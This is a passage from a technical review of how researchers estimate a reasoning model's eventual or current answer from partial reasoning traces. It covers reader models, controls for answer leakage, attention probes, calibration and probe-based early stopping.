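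Another of the nine tasks comes closer to asking for the current best answer. The researchers forced Qwen3-32B to answer multiple-choice questions after every sentence of its trace and calculated the entropy of the option probabilities. The reader or probe then had to estimate that entropy from the prefix. They scored the estimates with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true entropies}}$$

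A perfect method scores 1, and one that always gives the average entropy scores 0.

| Method | Same kind of questions | Other sets of questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that combines activations from the whole prefix | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Reader without examples | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Reader with a few examples | 0.24 | −2.28 |
| TF-IDF | 0.15 | Below zero |

The readers picked up some of the model's uncertainty on the original questions, most of which were graduate-level science. On other sets of questions, every method did worse than a constant guess. Ivanova and colleagues suspect this happened because the scale of the entropy differed between sets, with averages ranging from 0.03 on a reading-comprehension test to 0.45 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on hard science questions would predict too much uncertainty on the reading test. That explanation fits the reader given no examples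 less well, since it had no training questions. It may have treated the model's deliberation over the options as a sign of doubt, even though a forced answer would have shown almost none.

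## How can one tell whether the reader is reading or solving?

A reader model that names the right answer halfway through a trace may have found it in the text or worked it out from the question. The reply looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers can change what the reader sees, use a different reader or score different traces.

### Two problems called leakage

Papers use "leakage" for two different problems. In reader leakage, the reader already has the answer or works it out from the question. The other problem occurs when the prefix contains the answer as a string, such as "the answer is 18", so the reader only has to copy it.

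Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, separated the two in a study of the short explanations that models write for their answers. A second model, the simulator, had to predict the first model's output from the question and the explanation. A correct prediction reveals little about the explanation if the simulator could have guessed the output from the question alone, or if the explanation simply restates the output. Hase and colleagues therefore measured how much the explanation added to the question, separately for explanations that gave away the output by themselves and for those that did not:

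$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the simulator's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone. The equal weights keep the larger group from dominating, but they can give a tiny group half the score. In one dataset, about 97% of human-written explanations revealed the output, so the other 3% would determine half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the objection that frequent leakage can overwhelm this kind of averaging.

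A reader that copies a stated answer is adequate if the researcher only wants to know which answer a trace currently supports. Copying becomes a problem when the researcher claims that the reader followed the reasoning, or that the reasoning supported the answer before the text stated it.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how misleading copying can be. Garcia gave a small model worked solutions to school maths problems, with errors inserted in the last third of each. The errors lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that part included a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 when Garcia first removed the answer line and kept the reasoning. Without this comparison, the last third would have seemed to contain the most important reasoning.

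### An invented reader

Suppose a researcher gives a reader 1,000 unfinished traces on four-option questions and counts how often it predicts the model's eventual answer. The reader scores 85% with the unfinished trace and 80% with only the question. The model's eventual answer is wrong in 100 of the traces, and the reader predicts that answer in only 20 of them.

| Predictions that match the eventual answer | Traces that end right (900) | Traces that end wrong (100) | All |
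|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with the prefix | 830 | 20 | 85% |
| Reader without the prefix | 785 | 15 | 80% |
| Perfect solver that ignores the trace | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Random guessing | 225 | 25 | 25% |

The 85% is weak evidence by itself that the reader is reading the trace. The model is usually right, so a perfect solver would score 90% without seeing the trace.

The reader scored 80% without the prefix, so it could have got most of its score from the question alone. With the prefix, it may still have read the answer in cases where it could also have solved the problem. The prefix added five of the 20 points still available. This net gain could come from 50 new successes and no losses, or from 120 new successes and 70 losses, so the researcher should compare the two conditions trace by trace.

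The 20% is the most informative figure because reading and solving usually lead to different answers when the model is wrong. Here the reader did worse than random guessing and barely better than it did without the prefix. If 70 of the other 80 replies were the correct answer, the reader was mostly solving, whereas 70 replies of "N/A" would suggest that it found no clear evidence in the text.

A reader could also score low on these traces because the model made its mistake after the cut. In the counting example, two of the 16 continuations skip the second case, and no reader could predict from the prefix whether the original trace would skip it too. The researcher could avoid this problem by keeping only prefixes from which most free continuations end at the wrong answer.

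### Removing the trace or the question

The ideal results for a reader that only reads and one that only solves are easy to state:

| Test | Only reads | Only solves |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | No answer | Correct answer |
| No question | Answer supported by the text | No answer |
| Trace from another question | Other question's answer, or none | Correct answer |
| Trace edited to support another answer | The new answer | Correct answer |
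| Trace that ends wrong | The model's wrong answer, once the text supports it | Correct answer |

Real readers mix the two, and each test can go wrong in its own way.

The no-trace baseline measures what the reader can do with the question alone, which can be a lot. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the labels that a text classifier had assigned. In one condition, the models received only a description of the task and the names of the labels. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a model that always chose the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets the models scored above 70%, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about its behaviour. Adding explanations of the classifier usually changed the scores only slightly.

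A high question-only baseline leaves little room for the trace to improve accuracy. Garcia therefore requires a statistically significant gap between accuracy with the reasoning and accuracy with the question alone. For one set of 60 problems, Garcia kept only those that the reader, given only the question, got right less than half the time over three runs. One run would not be enough, because a reader that solves a question in half of its attempts might happen to fail the first time. When then given the prefix, it would succeed half the time even if the prefix were useless, and the researcher might attribute that success to the prefix.

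The baseline also cannot detect when the reader solves the problem with help from the prefix. In the counting example, a reader might answer 24 without the prefix and 18 with it. The prefix changed the answer, but its count had reached only 12, so the reader must have finished the count itself.

The opposite test is to withhold the question. If the reader can still name the answer, the text must contain it or enough information to work it out. Hase and colleagues used this test to identify explanations that revealed the output. To prepare their simulator for the test, they randomly hid the question or the explanation during training. A reader without this training may do badly simply because the input is unfamiliar.

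The bigger problem is that a prefix may make no sense without its question. A reader that sees only "The zero cannot come first, so it has two possible places" and "That makes 12" can't tell what the model is counting, or whether 12 is the total or a partial result. If a trace says "the second option fits best", the reader also needs the list of options. A reader that fails this test therefore wasn't necessarily solving the problem when it had the question. Passing doesn't prove that it was reading either, because many traces restate the question near the start, so the reader could still solve it.

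A compromise is to show the question but hide what the answer labels mean. An earlier study by Poché and others did this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The newer study shows that this creates another leak. It tested an uninformative explanation that only linked each anonymous label to its real name, such as Class_0 to "surgeon". With labels hidden, this explanation scored higher than every real explanation method tested, because the simulator could classify the text itself and then translate the result into the anonymous label. A reasoning trace that mentions both an option's letter and its content could likewise let a reader solve the question itself and then look up the matching letter.

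### Changing the reader

A weaker reader is less able to solve the question on its own. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses weaker readers to compare traces from 12 reasoning models. Its two main readers, with 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters, solved only 20% to 27% of the problems in each benchmark on their own.

These solo scores may understate the readers' ability. The readers could continue reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens after a prefix, but the system prompt for the maths problems instructed models to reply with only the final answer. If that prompt discouraged reasoning in the solo attempts, the traces would look more helpful than they were.

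A weak reader can also fail to understand a prefix that supports an answer, or copy whichever answer appears last. Garcia tested for copying by adding a wrong final line to correct reasoning. Most models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in at least 63% of cases, compared with 30% for a model with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion. So replacing a strong reader with a weak one may reduce solving but increase copying.

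Roytburg and colleagues also tried stronger readers on 151 maths problems. Their score is a reader's average accuracy over prefixes from the whole length of the trace. The table shows its lowest and highest values across the 12 reasoning models:

| Reader | Solo accuracy relative to the two weak readers | Accuracy with prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | One of the two | 49–75% |
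| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 points | 71–96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +53.1 points | 62–85% |

On its own, Qwen2.5-14B was hardly better than the weak readers, but it did better with prefixes than Llama-3.3-70B. Solo accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reader will use a trace. The readers ranked the 12 models in a fairly stable order, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.92 between the stronger readers and Phi-3-Mini, so a comparison between models may hold across readers even when the accuracy figures change.

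One can also tell the reader not to solve the question and allow it to answer "N/A". Running the same prompt without a trace tests whether this works, because a reader that follows the instruction should then return "N/A" every time. Changing the instruction was not enough in Poché and colleagues' experiments, where models generally agreed less with the classifier when explicitly told to simulate it. Their models had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so stronger readers might follow such instructions better.

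A reader that passes the no-trace test could still solve the question silently and then treat weak evidence for its own answer as a clear signal. The test would miss this because, without a trace, the reader has no evidence to misread. An overcautious reader may make the opposite mistake and return "N/A" when the trace implies an answer without stating it.

### Changing the trace

Pairing the question with a trace from another question shows whether the reply depends on the trace's content. If the reader still answers correctly, it must have got the answer from the question, unless the question is multiple-choice and the reader copied a letter from the wrong trace that happened to be right. But the mismatch may be so obvious that a reader ignores the trace and solves the question, even though it would have relied on a relevant trace. The wrong trace can also interfere with solving, as it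 did in Carlon and colleagues' experiment.

A model can give a correct answer even when the reasoning it writes is irrelevant. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. This experiment was about training, so it doesn't show how an ordinary reader would respond to a swapped trace.

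A closer comparison gives the reader two traces for the same question that ended with different answers. The reader's knowledge of the question is the same in both cases, so a consistent difference between its replies must come from the text. If the model rarely produces such pairs, researchers can create them by editing a trace.

Garcia's wrong final lines are a simple version of this edit, but the result for the 32-billion-parameter model has two explanations. Because the reasoning was still correct, the model may have followed it and rejected the final line, or it may have solved the problem itself. Changing the reasoning too would be more informative. In the counting example, the text could multiply the zero's two possible places by seven instead of six and reach 14 for the first case. A reader asked for the result so far should then return 14, while one that corrects the mistake should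 return 12. Changing the two places to three would work less well, because it gives 18, which is also the correct total for the whole problem.

Roytburg and colleagues made edits of this kind to test whether weak models could detect errors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert one plausible mistake into a correct trace and carry it through to a wrong conclusion. They rejected edits that contained phrases such as "I made a mistake" or left the answer unchanged, and aimed to keep each edited trace within 15% of the original's length. Only 68% of the edited maths traces and 55% of those on graduate-level science questions did so, so a reader might notice signs of editing.

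A reader may also detect the mistake and give a different answer from the trace's. Phi-3-Mini solved only about 21% of the maths problems alone, but its balanced accuracy at telling edited traces from correct ones was 86.5% (guessing would give 50%). A weak reader therefore won't necessarily repeat a trace's mistake. On the science questions, however, Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy was only 57%.

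Editing a prefix also changes the distribution over eventual answers, and the reasoning model might still correct the mistake if it continued. A researcher testing predictions of the eventual answer would therefore need to sample new continuations from the edited text.

### Scoring only traces that end wrong

If the model has already made mistakes, researchers can use them without any editing. They can count how often the reader gives the model's own wrong answer and compare this with the no-trace baseline on the same questions. The baseline is essential because models tend to make similar errors. Poché and colleagues show this in their results, and they recommend including extra cases in which the model is wrong so that a good solver cannot get a high score.

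This control leaves a small and unusually hard set of questions. Some traces also end wrong because of a formatting error or a token limit, and these should not count as evidence about reading.

Roytburg and colleagues tested readers on wrong traces but scored them against the correct answer. The readers' average accuracy was 33 points lower than on correct traces, and Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on maths fell from 53.0% to 18.5%. The wrong traces may involve harder problems, which would account for part of the drop.

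Models ranked similarly on correct and wrong traces, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81, which is evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the high scores. The researchers reasoned that if high-scoring models merely made their answers easy to copy, their wrong traces should mislead readers the most, and the ranking should reverse on those traces. But every wrong reply gets the same score, so the scores cannot show how often the reader returned the answer that the model had reached.

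### Removing prefixes that state the answer

The controls so far mainly address reader leakage. To deal with copying, researchers have to find where a trace first states its answer and separate the prefixes that end before that point from those that end after it. Two studies from 2026 do this in different ways.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces on MATH, GPQA and logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT). They cut the traces after every third sentence and scored the readers' answers only on traces that ended with the correct answer. To detect the correct answer in a maths trace, they used text-matching rules that look for it in a box, after "the answer is", in a sentence that starts with "Therefore", or as a standalone value. For the other benchmarks, a language model reads one sentence with the text before it and returns the option given as the conclusion in that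 sentence, or "N" if there is none.

They checked the detectors against hand-labelled sentences:

| Benchmark | Sentences checked | Flagged sentences that did state an answer | Stated answers that the detector found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 92% | 74% |
| GPQA | 37 | 67% | 86% |
| LSAT | 68 | 68% | 71% |

The GPQA sample contained only seven sentences that stated an answer, so its 86% means six out of seven. On the other two benchmarks, the detectors missed more than a quarter of such sentences, so some prefixes counted as "answer-free" must still contain the answer.

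The first detected statement typically came 87% to 89% of the way through the trace. Roytburg and colleagues dropped every prefix that contained a detected statement and recalculated the scores. The averages below cover all 12 reasoning models:

| Benchmark | Average score, all prefixes | Average score, answer-free prefixes | Correlation between the two rankings | Rank of Kimi-K2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
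| MATH | 44.6% | 42.7% | 0.87 | 1st, then 6th |
| GPQA | 54.8% | 49.4% | 0.61 | 2nd, then 9th |
| LSAT | 47.5% | 43.5% | 0.92 | 1st, then 4th |

The averages changed little, partly because most prefixes came before the answer. But the score for traces by Kimi-K2-Thinking fell by 11 to 22 points, which suggests that readers often succeeded on those traces by copying an answer stated early. Rankings from the first half of each trace also matched the full rankings closely (0.85 to 0.96), although about 10% of the first-half maths prefixes still contained a detected answer.

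For half of the models, the maths score rose after the removal. Removing answers that readers could copy should not make the task easier, so the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of prefixes. The detector found no answer in 16% of the correct maths traces, so all their prefixes stayed in, including late ones that may state the answer in a form the rules missed. Such prefixes would make up a larger share of the late prefixes that remained.

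Cheng and colleagues looked for the earliest full statement of the answer. If a statement ran across two segments of the trace, their judge had to choose the later one, where the answer became complete. Instead of recalculating accuracy without the later prefixes, they reported how often a receiver's first correct answer came before the statement. These are the first successes that would survive the removal:

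| Benchmark | Forced answers | Free to continue reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

Deleting stated answers would eliminate nearly all first successes on AIME under forced answering, but few when the receiver could keep reasoning. It would also leave most first successes on MMLU-Pro, where receivers can draw on their own knowledge.

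Another weakness appears with ZebraLogic, whose puzzles ask for a complete table, such as who lives in which house and owns which phone. The judge looked for a statement of the whole solution, so it could miss a table that the trace had only partly filled in. A second judging prompt tracked the individual cells. When receivers first succeeded under forced answering, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the correct cells on average, so they may have copied most of the table and inferred the rest. When they could continue reasoning, the average was only 37.7%.

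On AIME, 494 prefixes turned a receiver's failure into a success before the answer appeared. Even these are evidence that the receiver solved the problem with help rather than read an answer, because it still had to finish the work.

Most of these detectors look for the correct answer. If a trace ends with a wrong answer, researchers would have to search for that answer instead. The detector for GPQA and LSAT could do this unchanged because it returns whichever option the sentence identifies as correct.

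### Applying the controls to an outside judge

Zhai and colleagues showed their outside judge the problem and did not let it abstain. They also did not measure how often it answered correctly when given no reasoning steps, so we cannot know how many of its early correct answers came from the problem alone.

Two of their examples show why the first correct cut is ambiguous. One problem gives the domain of $\log x^2$ as $x < a$ or $x > b$ and asks for $a + b$. The first of the trace's 86 steps establishes that both numbers are zero, so the text has almost stated the answer by the first correct cut, which comes after that step. The first correct cut also comes after the first step in the circular seating problem, but there most of the solution had to come from outside the text.

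Scoring only traces that ended correctly made it harder to tell reading from solving, because both then lead to the same answer. If the judge solved problems itself, it would succeed too early, which would inflate the redundancy figures of 31% to 60%. The judge may also have missed answers that the text supported, which would lower those figures.

Stated answers also make another test by Zhai and colleagues harder to interpret. They deleted one step at a time and asked for the answer again. Only 80 of 8,507 deletions on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K changed a right answer to a wrong one. They conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable. But if a trace states its answer twice, the reader can still copy it after either statement is deleted, and the problem also remains visible.

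Several of these gaps would take little work to close. The researchers could run the judge with the same prompt but no steps, then report results separately for the problems it fails without them. They could allow "N/A" as a reply and mark where each trace's eventual answer first appears. They also have 640 traces that did not end correctly. In those that reached a definite wrong answer, the judge's replies after that answer appears would show whether it reports the trace's answer or corrects it.

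## What does a trained answer-prediction head learn to predict?

An answer-prediction head usually starts with random weights and learns only from the traces researchers train it on. It therefore brings in less outside knowledge than a reader model, which has already learned a good deal of mathematics and science before it processes a trace. But the head will learn anything that helps it match its training labels. Those labels may record the reasoning model's final answer, the correct answer, or what the reasoning model wrote when forced to stop.

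### From activations to a prediction

Most heads are probes, which take activations as input. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple one for yes-or-no questions, which needs activations only from the last token before the reasoning starts. The researchers average these activations over the training questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", then subtract the average for those it answers "no". The more closely a new question's activations align with the resulting direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The researchers also randomize which option letter stands for "yes", so the probe can't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

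This design suits a single fixed position. In a long trace, the best clue to the answer may lie hundreds of tokens back, so Boppana and colleagues used an attention probe, which can draw on every token in the prefix. In its simplest form, such a probe gives each token $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and averages the activations $h_i$ from one layer:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad m_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i h_i$$

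The average $m_k$ has the same size however long the prefix is. A second step turns it into a probability for each option $a$:

$$g_k(a) = \frac{e^{w_a \cdot m_k}}{\sum_b e^{w_b \cdot m_k}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $q$ and the option vectors $w_a$ to reduce a loss, usually $-\ln g_k(A)$, where $A$ is the label. The loss is 0.11 when the probe gives the label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

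Boppana and colleagues recorded activations from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of four-option MMLU exam questions. They trained a separate probe for each layer to predict the letter that the model eventually chose. They cut the training traces at random lengths so that the probes would learn to predict this letter at any point. They tested the probes at every position in the traces for 528 new questions.

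For DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the eventual answer letter with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over the positions in each trace and then over questions. This figure comes from the layer and training settings that did best on the test questions, so it is probably slightly too high. A linear probe that used only the current token's activations reached 31.85%, compared with about 28% by chance.

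Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not maintain its answer at every token. The attention probe can use relevant tokens from anywhere in the prefix, so its success means that the prefix contains a clue to the eventual letter, possibly in an early sentence, even if the latest activations contain no answer. The linear probe was also trained with settings tuned for the attention probe, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

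A head's accuracy depends heavily on its training settings. The attention probe scored only about 25.5% at the lowest of three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. A head may therefore fail because it was poorly trained, even if the activations contain the answer.

### Confidence and new questions

A head is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Boppana and colleagues' probes for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated on MMLU-Redux and remained so on GPQA-Diamond without further training. Their probes for gpt-oss-120b were also well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but were overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

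Because the probe is well calibrated, we can stop the model once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and kept the same share of the accuracy.

Even a perfectly calibrated head can give a probability that differs from $p_k(a)$ on a particular trace, because calibration only constrains averages. For example, a head might give an answer a probability of 0.8 at two equally common kinds of prefix, while the model's own probability of ending at that answer is 0.6 at one kind and 1 at the other. The head would still be perfectly calibrated, because 0.6 and 1 average to 0.8.

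Accuracy fell on the new questions, to 67.77% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% for gpt-oss-120b. The probes may transfer imperfectly, but the models may also settle on an answer later when questions are harder, which would make any predictor less accurate early in the trace. To find out, Boppana and colleagues trained the probes further on 19 GPQA questions, and accuracy rose by only 0.01 and 0.21 points. But they used the same low learning rate at which a new probe had learned almost nothing from thousands of MMLU questions, so 19 more questions could hardly have changed the probes. A probe trained properly on GPQA might still do better.

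### What the labels measure

With enough data and a flexible enough head, training on the loss above leads to a known result. If $x_k$ is the head's input at a prefix, the best possible output is

$$g^*(a \mid x_k) = P(A = a \mid x_k)$$

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for labels that record whether the final answer was right.

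When $A$ is the eventual answer, the formula gives the average of $p_k(a)$ over all prefixes that give the head the same input. Training needs only one final answer per trace, because the randomness in individual answers averages out over many traces. The head learns to predict the model's final answer, accounting for later errors and reversals to the extent that the prefix makes them predictable.

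When $A$ is the ground-truth answer, the head estimates the correct answer. Its prediction may differ from the answer the model is heading for, and training rewards this whenever the model's answer would be wrong. If researchers instead train the head on forced answers, it estimates what the model would write after a particular stop prompt.

In the counting example, cut after "That makes 12," an ideal head of each kind would give a different result:

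| Training label | Quantity estimated | Ideal output at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual answer | $p_k(a)$ | 18: 0.875; 12: 0.125 |
| Ground-truth answer | $a^*$ | 18 |
| Forced answer at the same prefix | $F_k(s)$ | 12 |

Neither of the first two heads is trained to estimate the model's current answer. Even if the model favoured 12 at this point, training would push both heads towards 18. A head trained on forced answers comes closer to estimating the current answer, but one trained with a single stop prompt would partly learn the effects of that prompt's wording. Ivanova and colleagues, whose heads estimated the entropy of forced answers, compared five stop prompts on five questions. They consider the measure broadly robust, although the entropies from different prompts had a mean rank correlation of 0.62.

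The difference between the first two heads is easy to miss in practice. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 traces on four-option questions, and 900 of them end with the correct answer. Two heads of the same design read the same prefix of each trace:

| Outcome | Eventual-answer head | Ground-truth head |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the correct answer, traces that end right (900) | 840 | 870 |
| Predicts the model's wrong answer, traces that end wrong (100) | 70 | 25 |
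| Predicts the correct answer, traces that end wrong (100) | 15 | 55 |
| Predicts another option, traces that end wrong (100) | 15 | 20 |
| Matches the eventual answer, all traces | 91.0% | 89.5% |

The overall scores differ by only 1.5 points because the two kinds of label are identical in 900 traces. On the other 100 traces, where the model's answer is wrong, the first head predicts the model's answer 70 times and the second 25 times. As with readers, some of the first head's 15 correct answers on these traces may come from cases where the reasoning went wrong only after the cut.

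Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained attention probes to predict Qwen3-8B's eventual answers to MMLU-Redux questions and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions. On the 102 that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer at 79.8% of positions and the correct answer at 11.5%. It was therefore predicting the model's answer rather than solving the questions.

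Some of those positions came after the trace had mentioned the letter the model eventually chose. Among 242 questions with test positions both before and after the first mention, the probe's accuracy was 73.1% before it, well above chance, and 90.0% after it.

A ground-truth head might predict the right answer when the model gets it wrong, if the activations contain enough information to reach that answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports evidence of such information on school arithmetic problems. The researchers copied activations from single tokens of a written solution into a second run, where the same model had to answer the same question directly. The second run often produced the correct answer even when the written solution had reached a wrong one.

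### Predicting whether an answer is right

Earlier work often had the simpler goal of predicting whether the answer the model has just written is correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each answer and label it correct or incorrect by comparing it with the true answer. They then trained a small network to predict this label from the activations at the chunk's last token.

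The probes worked on six reasoning models. Their area under the curve (AUC) was mostly above 0.7, but only 0.67 for one model on logic questions. AUC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Many of the selected probes were linear. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' weak linear result because Zhang and colleagues probed only the ends of chunks, where an answer had just appeared.

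They also tried to predict correctness before the answer was written. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, prediction accuracy was 65% after a tenth of the chunk's paragraphs, 69% halfway through, and 79% at its peak. Some of this early success may come from recognising easy questions, since a model usually gets those right whatever it writes next.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) forced answers at different points in each trace. They trained one head to predict whether the forced answer was correct, and another to predict whether it agreed with the answer at the full reasoning budget. The agreement head needed no answer key for training, yet it transferred better to three new benchmarks. The correctness head was overconfident, partly because the model never solved some of the test questions.

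In one trace, the model first reached the answer 63 at step 38, and the agreement head gave a 72% probability that this would match the final answer. The probability fell to 48% as the model rechecked its work, then rose to 98.5% at step 41, when the model reached 63 again. The drop could mean that the check might have changed the answer, or that the model would have given a different answer if forced to answer during the check.

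Subhnil and colleagues found that heads trained differently can make opposite predictions from the same activations. They sampled continuations along incorrect traces from Qwen3 models and distinguished two kinds of failure. In a near miss, some continuations from every tested point still reached the right answer. In the other kind, one step made the trace practically unrecoverable.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a head trained on final correctness gave a random unrecoverable trace a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time. A second head, trained partly on the success rates of continuations, did so 40% of the time. The two heads also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the different training labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

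The first head was well calibrated overall, but at the end of the trace it rated 81% of the unrecoverable traces as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. These errors had little effect on overall calibration because incorrect traces were a minority of the data.

A head may also predict correctness from information that the model itself does not use. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found a direction in the activations that predicted correctness, but changing the activations along it did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

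### Four targets in one head

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, trained a single head on four yes-or-no targets. Their system, BELT, decides when to stop a reasoning model, and for this purpose the likely effect of further reasoning matters as much as the current answer. Let $a_i$ be the forced answer at cut $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. At the natural end of the trace, $T$, these become the eventual answer and its correctness. The targets are

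$$\text{Now}_i = y_i, \qquad \text{End}_i = y_T$$

$$\text{Later}_i = \mathbf{1}\{y_j = 1 \text{ for some } j > i\}, \qquad \text{Same}_i = \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a_T\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ means 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the counting example, where 18 is correct, different traces would receive these labels at the first cut:

| Answers at the first cut, a later cut and the end | Now | End | Later | Same |
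|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12, 18, 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 18, 18, 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Same compares only the current and eventual answers, so the third trace counts as the same even though its answer changed in between. Later is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, but also when an answer that is already right stays right at the next cut.

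Ni and colleagues made the labels by forcing an answer after every fourth block of text in completed traces. For the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-1.7B, the training set had 3,918 maths questions with up to eight traces each. The head compresses each token's activations to 768 numbers and passes them through two small transformer layers. Its four outputs are the probabilities of the four targets. The training loss weights the four targets equally.

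In a second stage, Ni and colleagues freeze the head and fit a linear stopping rule to maximise utility, which they define as accuracy minus a penalty for each token. If the penalty changes, they can refit the rule or move its threshold without retraining the head. On five maths benchmarks not used for training, BELT saved an average of 41% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think, with no loss of accuracy.

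Removing Same from the stopping rule lowered utility at all five token prices tested, by at most 0.0068, which is equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Adding Later to the training targets Now and End saved another 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points of tokens at a fixed tolerance for lost accuracy. When the token price was high, the fitted rule tended to stop where End was low relative to Now, meaning that more reasoning was unlikely to help.

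These results measure the quality of stopping decisions, so they test the individual predictions only indirectly. Now and Same also depend on the stop prompt, and a forced output with no readable answer counts as 0 for both. None of the four targets identifies the answer itself, so a head could correctly predict that the answer will stay the same without containing any information about whether it is 12 or 18.

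*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* trained a related probe to detect when a trace has passed its commitment boundary, the point where confidence rises most. The model stops after the probe classifies several steps in a row as past the boundary. This saved computation more effectively than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length.

### Answers without fixed options

Boppana and colleagues' probe has one learned vector for each of four answer letters. Every training question provides examples for the same four vectors, and the activations can link each letter to its meaning in the current question. Open-ended questions don't share such a small set of answers. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so if a head had a vector for each number, most of the vectors would get few training examples. The problem is worse when answers are names, formulas or sentences, because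 a head can't return an answer it has no output for.

A fixed list still works if the set of possible answers is small. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used linear probes to look for numerical results in artificial arithmetic problems. Each probe covered one token position, one layer and one variable, and was trained on 10,000 examples labelled with the correct value. A correct prediction at a given position suggests that the model has already computed that value. Even in this narrow setting, every variable needed its own set of probes.

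Another approach uses the model's whole vocabulary as the list. *Tele-Lens*, the method in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, passes the activations through a small trained adapter and then through the model's own output layer, which gives a probability for every token the model can write. Tele-Lens still predicts one token at a time, so an answer such as 406 may need several predictions.

**Scoring candidates** removes the need for a separate output for each answer. Han and colleagues represent each candidate $j$ by its own activations, $a_j$, and compute how well it matches the activations $x$ at the current position:

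$$s_j = (Ux) \cdot (Va_j)$$

The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each set of activations to four numbers. Because the same matrices apply to every candidate, the head can score answers that never appeared in training. But someone has to supply the list of candidates, perhaps from sampled continuations, and the head cannot predict an answer missing from that list.

This head can also fail when the candidate answers are similar. When Han and colleagues tried it on MMLU, where the options often have similar meanings, it failed to recover even an artificial signal they had added to the activations. They then replaced the option texts with a fixed code for each position in the list, which in effect turned the head back into one for lettered options.

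Targets such as correctness and agreement do not use the list. Ni and colleagues' head for OLMo-3-7B-Think was trained only on maths but also worked on programming problems, where it saved 30% to 44% of tokens and lost at most one percentage point of accuracy.

The most flexible replacement is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested such models on tasks such as recovering a secret word that another model hints at but never states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and software inserts one token's activations at each placeholder. The oracle then answers a question such as "Which answer does the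 model favour?"

How well an oracle can report the model's current answer depends on its training. In the training recipe from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the target is the next step of a chain of thought in only 5% of the data, and a response the model gives without thinking in another 20%. The rest concerns the user or ordinary web text. An oracle trained this way would have to extrapolate to report a current or eventual answer from the middle of a long trace.

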